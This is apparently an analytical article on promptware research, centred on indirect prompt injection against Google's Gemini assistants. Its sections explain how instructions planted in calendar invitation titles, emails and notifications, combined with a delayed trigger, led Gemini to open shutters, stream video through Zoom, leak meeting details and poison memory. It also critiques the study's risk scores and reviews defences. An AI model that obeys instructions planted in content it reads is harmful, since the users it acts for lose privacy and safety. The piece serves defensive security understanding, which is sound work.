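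The revision applies the seven stages to 36 attacks: three from 2023, 12 from 2024 and 21 from 2025 and early 2026. Seven of the attacks from 2024 and 15 of the later ones had four or more stages, but none from 2023 did. These total 22, although the abstract gives 21. Lateral movement appears in eight of the latest 21 attacks and in none of the first three. Only two of the 36 achieved command and control through prompts alone.

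These counts are weak evidence about crime, because most of the 36 cases are researchers' demonstrations. The authors also chose the cases and decided which stages each one reached. How complete an attack looks depends on the list of stages. In January, the authors said seven examples followed the whole five-stage chain, but by the seven-stage count, no attack gets past five.

The revision also reviews about 20 kinds of defence. Every defence that the authors class as preventing a step of an attack, not just making it harder, seriously restricts what the application can do. They found no defences against reconnaissance and only three against lateral movement. One of the three is the worm detector by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, which acts only after the first infection.

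So far, the people spreading the idea are mostly close to its origin. Nassi helped coin the word, and Cohen isn't an author of the kill-chain paper. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, brought the idea to a much larger audience. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) wrote an essay for policymakers, *The Promptware Kill Chain*, which has the same title as the paper and adds Elad Feldman, one of Nassi's doctoral students, as an author. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where Schneier is an affiliate, publicised the essay in *promptware kill chain* (2026). SC Media's *Promptware kill chain* is a trade-press summary.

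The security company Kodem responded more critically in *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem*, objecting that the paper relies too much on the comparison with malware and doesn't specify well enough which design controls would prevent harm. The objection about controls applies more to the January version than to the revision, which reviews defences at length. The objection about malware is partly justified, especially for "privilege escalation", which in ordinary computing means gaining permissions that an account didn't have. A jailbroken model has the same tools as before and is only more likely to misuse them, as Nassi and colleagues acknowledge. The shop's chatbot could write a command to change prices because its developer had connected it to the database, and the jailbreak gave it no new access.

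## Attacks on Google's Gemini assistants through calendar invitations

For *Invitation Is All You Need!*, which they presented at DEF CON in 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair attacked Google's Gemini, a product in public use. The worm and promptware papers of 2024 had mostly tested programs that their authors had written. The three researchers tested Gemini's web version, its mobile app and Google Assistant, the voice assistant on Android phones, which by then ran on Gemini. They used only their own accounts as the victims' accounts.

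### From an invitation to an open window

Suppose Anna controls the windows in her flat through Google Home, and an attacker wants to open them. The attacker, who needs only her email address, sends her a meeting invitation with an instruction to Gemini in the title. Depending on Anna's settings, the event may appear in her calendar before she responds.

Later, Anna asks Gemini what meetings she has this week. Gemini consists of an orchestrator and agents for services such as Calendar, Gmail and Google Home. The orchestrator gets the events from the calendar agent, which returns their titles, including the attacker's. The instruction is now in the orchestrator's context, along with Anna's request.

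Google had tried to prevent this kind of attack. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, so the calendar agent can't call Google Home. Each agent also works in a private context and shares only its output with the orchestrator, but in this attack the output contains the instruction. Google also stopped injected text from starting an unrelated agent immediately, so the instruction is to wait. After Anna reads her list of meetings and makes some harmless reply, the orchestrator starts the Google Home agent, which opens the windows.

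Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had first used the delay against Gemini in February 2024, according to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025). Wired also reports that the demonstration, in a Tel Aviv flat, moved the smart shutters over four windows. This matters for the risk scores below, because raising a shutter exposes the flat to view but doesn't give a burglar entry.

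### Five classes of threat

Nassi, Cohen and Yair sort their 14 threats into five classes. Every attack begins with the first.

- **Short-term context poisoning** changes Gemini's behaviour for one conversation. In one demonstration, the assistant told the user that a medical test had come back positive, then became abusive.
- **Long-term memory poisoning** adds the attacker's text to what Gemini remembers about the user between conversations. The outcome is disinformation that persists in later conversations.
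- **Tool misuse** turns an agent's own tools against the user. The calendar agent read the attacker's invitation and then deleted another event.
- **Automatic agent invocation** starts a different agent from the one that read the instruction, as when a calendar entry opened the window.
- **Automatic app invocation** starts another app on the user's phone and exploits that app's permissions. Gemini opened Zoom and joined the attacker's meeting, which streamed video of the user. This class works only on Android.

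By making Gemini open a web page in the phone's browser, the researchers could also estimate the user's location from the phone's internet address, or start a download. They could steal data the same way. In one test, Gemini opened a web address that contained the titles of six of the user's meetings, and the server recorded them. The email version of this attack sent out the subject line of one message. The paper calls this "exfiltration of a user's emails" and gives it the highest privacy rating, but doesn't show the theft of an email's full text.

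In the paper, the authors say they recorded demonstrations of all 14 threats, but the text supports this for only 11. For phishing, they got Gemini to recommend a link to a real fundraising page and argue that the link could as easily lead to a fake login page. For a worm, they argue that an attacker could steal a victim's contacts along with the emails and then write to those contacts. For disinformation, they cite Rehberger's earlier attack on Gemini's memory and add no test of their own. On the study's website, Nassi and colleagues also show no demonstration of phishing or the worm, and they credit Rehberger with the memory attack. The talk abstract on Cohen's site nevertheless lists both phishing and the worm among the speakers' demonstrations.

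Cohen and his coauthors came close to demonstrating phishing, because they got Gemini to present a link of their choosing. They were much further from demonstrating a worm. They didn't show Gemini revealing a contact list or the infection spreading to a second user's assistant, so Cohen's evidence for worms still comes from Morris II.

### How the authors scored the risk

Cohen and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars, to assess how much danger these attacks pose to an ordinary user. Under the standard, engineers list what an attacker could do, rate the harm and the likelihood, and combine the two ratings into a risk.

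The authors rate financial, operational, safety and privacy harm from negligible to critical, and the highest of the four ratings becomes the threat's impact. For the opened window, they rate the financial harm negligible and the operational harm minor, because Anna can close it. They rate the safety harm severe, since a burglar could climb in, and the privacy harm critical, since someone could photograph her at home. The privacy rating therefore makes the impact critical. Without it, the final risk would be one step lower.

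Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The table shows the scores for the window, first for Gemini as tested and then with the paper's proposed defences.

| Factor | Without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop or phone) | 1 (a cluster of graphics processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (a PhD in AI) |
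| Opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the assistant works inside) |
| Preparation | 3 (under a day) | 0 (months) |
| User's part | 2 (a common request) | 2 (a common request) |
| Average | 2.5, "very likely" | 1.17, "unlikely" |
| Risk, with critical impact | Critical | Medium |

The authors assigned all these scores by judgement. They didn't measure how often Gemini obeyed an invitation, and they give no success rate for any attack. "Likelihood" here means how easy an attack is for someone who has decided to try it, and the authors also call this score "practicality". No factor covers how many people would want to carry out an attack such as opening Anna's windows, so an attack rated "very likely" can still be very rare.

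The ratings aren't entirely consistent either. The text rates the impact of disinformation as minor, which would make the risk medium under the paper's matrix, but the results table lists the impact as negligible and the risk as low.

### The 73% figure

According to the abstract, 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. The paper lists four critical risks (the video stream, the window, email theft and the worm), two very high ones (phishing and theft of meeting details) and four high ones (abuse, the boiler, the lights and the user's location). These are ten of the 14 threats, or 71%.

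The 73% probably comes from counting rows in the results table. The table has 15 rows because the Zoom attack has two, one for a calendar invitation and one for an email, and 11 of 15 is 73%. The talk's abstracts on Cohen's site and in the CODE BLUE programme support this explanation, since both give 73% alongside 15 exploits.

The difference of two percentage points matters little compared with what the percentage counts, which depends on how the researchers divided up the attacks. They list the boiler and the lights as separate threats, though both use the same method on the same agent, and they didn't test two of the six threats they rated most serious. The figure summarizes their opinions about a list they wrote, and doesn't measure what share of Gemini's users were in danger.

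### The defences they propose

The improved scores in the table assume five defences working together:

- **Context isolation** keeps each agent's context private, so that only its output reaches the orchestrator.
- **Chaining prevention** stops agents from starting one another and requires the user's approval when one step triggers several tools.
- **Input and output validation** uses fixed rules to look for offensive language or attempts to call an agent.
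- **Control flow integrity** requires the user's approval for actions that involve outside data, or forbids them.
- **A/B testing** compares the outcome with and without the outside data and asks the user if the two differ.

According to the paper, Gemini already had the first of these and part of the second, but the window attack still worked. The rest of chaining prevention limits what can happen in a single step, but the window opens in a later step. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from the other three. Control flow integrity looks the most promising, because a strict version would stop Gemini from using Google Home after it had read a stranger's invitation, whatever the invitation said. It would also get in the way when Anna checks her calendar and then wants Gemini to turn on the heating.

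The authors didn't build or test this combination. The window attack's average of 1.17 puts it in their "unlikely" category, just below the 1.2 where "moderately likely" begins. One more point on any factor would move it into that category and make its risk high.

They also suggest a countdown with a cancel button before an action, a notice afterwards and a way to undo the action. They leave the countdown out of the scores because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. Asking the user for approval has the same weakness. They advise users to turn off any agent they don't need.

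### Google's response

The authors sent Google a report of the attacks, with videos, on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences and met the authors online on 6 March. On 26 June, it asked them to include a statement in the paper.

By then Google had described its approach in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published on 13 June, which thanks Nassi, Cohen and Yair and lists five layers around the model. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files and filter them out. Google adds text around the content to remind the model to stick to the user's task. A filter removes suspicious links and blocks images from outside addresses. Gemini asks for confirmation before risky actions such as deleting an event, and it tells users when it has stopped an attack. Google had also trained the Gemini 2.5 models on examples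 of attacks.

In its statement on the study, Google says it strengthened the confirmations, link checks and classifiers, then reran the study's prompts with many variations. It doesn't say how many still worked. According to the paper, the five layers either failed or weren't in place during the attacks.

In its statement, Google also called the paper's techniques "theoretical", an odd word for attacks that had raised real shutters and started a video call. The word would fit the worm, and perhaps Google meant that no criminal had used the methods. Google was less dismissive in its other comments. In the full statement, it credits the three researchers with helping it "spot and shut down" a new attack, and Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, told Wired that the work had "accelerated" its defences. Bruce Schneier, who later co-wrote the kill-chain paper with Nassi,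 called the study "really good research on practical attacks" in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* on Schneier on Security.

### Does industry underrate these attacks?

The authors wrote the paper partly to change how security professionals view attacks on AI. They say many professionals learned about these attacks from a decade of research on image classifiers. Those attacks changed pixels too slightly for people to notice, and usually required a copy of the model, a cluster of graphics processors and an expert in the field. Many also failed against real products. The authors argue that professionals therefore concluded that attacks on AI were exotic, and kept that view when language models arrived.

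Cohen had himself made an attack of the older kind, the version of Morris II carried in an image. The Gemini attacks needed only an email address and some sentences in what Cohen described to Wired as "plain English". The study is convincing on this point, because writing an instruction in an invitation is far easier than computing changes to an image, and it worked on a product whose inner workings the researchers couldn't see.

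They also say that, as of early 2025, applications built on language models were more susceptible to promptware than to traditional memory errors such as buffer overflows, but they offer no measurements for that comparison. They hope the paper will do for language models what the 2015 remote hack of a Jeep Cherokee did for connected cars.

There are several reasons to think the danger to a typical user was smaller than "critical" suggests. One is that Google Calendar lets users accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond by email. Wen said the researchers had changed the default setting. The researchers answered that some of their attacks used an email subject or a document title instead. The paper describes email versions of the Zoom attack and the data theft, but not of the window attack. The researchers also argue that most people keep the default,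 without saying which setting that is. Their better argument is that a jealous spouse, a boss or a former friend is already a known sender, and such people might well want to track or film someone.

Anna also has to ask Gemini about her calendar and, for the more serious attacks, reply to the answer. Cohen and his co-authors note that people check their meetings several times a day, and call this a "1/2-click" attack, halfway between one that needs the victim's help and one that doesn't. This view is reasonable for people who use Gemini to read their calendar, but someone who opens the calendar app instead is safe from the attack.

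Finally, Wen said that prompt injection attacks in the real world were "exceedingly rare" and that no malicious hacker had used these ones. The authors acknowledge that few attacks have occurred in the wild, but see this as one reason the industry is complacent. Both can be right, because a low number of attacks is good evidence about the danger in 2025 but weak evidence about later years, especially if the attacks require as few resources as the authors say. Rehberger told Wired that the attacks might take some effort, but that the study showed how serious the consequences could be.

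### How Gemini's defences have held up

The best test of Google's fixes so far is SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair*, published on 3 June 2026. In it, Yair, who co-wrote the calendar study, reports that the study's delayed method now failed every time. He then found a new method that used message notifications on Android phones and brought back almost all the old effects, including the opened windows and the Zoom stream.

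Yair also got Gemini to save false information to its long-term memory. He writes that the attacks in the 2025 study never did this, which confirms that this part of the original list was borrowed. The new method stored a false name for the user and set up a recurring task to read the user's recent messages every evening. The false name was saved to the user's account, so it would also appear on their other devices.

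Yair reported this to Google on 17 August 2025, less than eight weeks after Google's statement on the first study. The authors had predicted that an attacker facing good defences would need a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the guardrails and months of preparation. Yair found the weakness by trial and error, working from outside Google. Google hadn't deployed exactly the defences scored in the paper, and Yair knew Gemini far better than most attackers would. Still, if the equipment score were raised from 1 to 3 because the attack needs only ordinary devices, that change alone would raise the average to 1.5 and the risk of the window attack to high.

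The new attack also got around the confirmation step, because users could approve an action without realising it. According to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*, this was most worrying for drivers and others who use the assistant hands-free. On 14 November 2025, Google confirmed that better classifiers had stopped the attack. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used it in real attacks.

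SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported in January on another attack through calendar invitations, in which the security company Miggo hid an instruction in an invitation's description. According to Android Authority, Gemini copied the user's private meeting details into a new event that the attacker could see, while giving the user a harmless answer. Google has since added protections against this attack too.

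Google now says that prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). Its staff and automated systems look for new attacks, generate variations on each one and use them to retrain the classifiers and the model. Google can change fixed rules, such as which tools Gemini may use one after another, more quickly because they need no retraining. It also runs simulated attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs with each new defence switched on and off. Gavish says that attacks on the model now succeed less often, but gives no rates.
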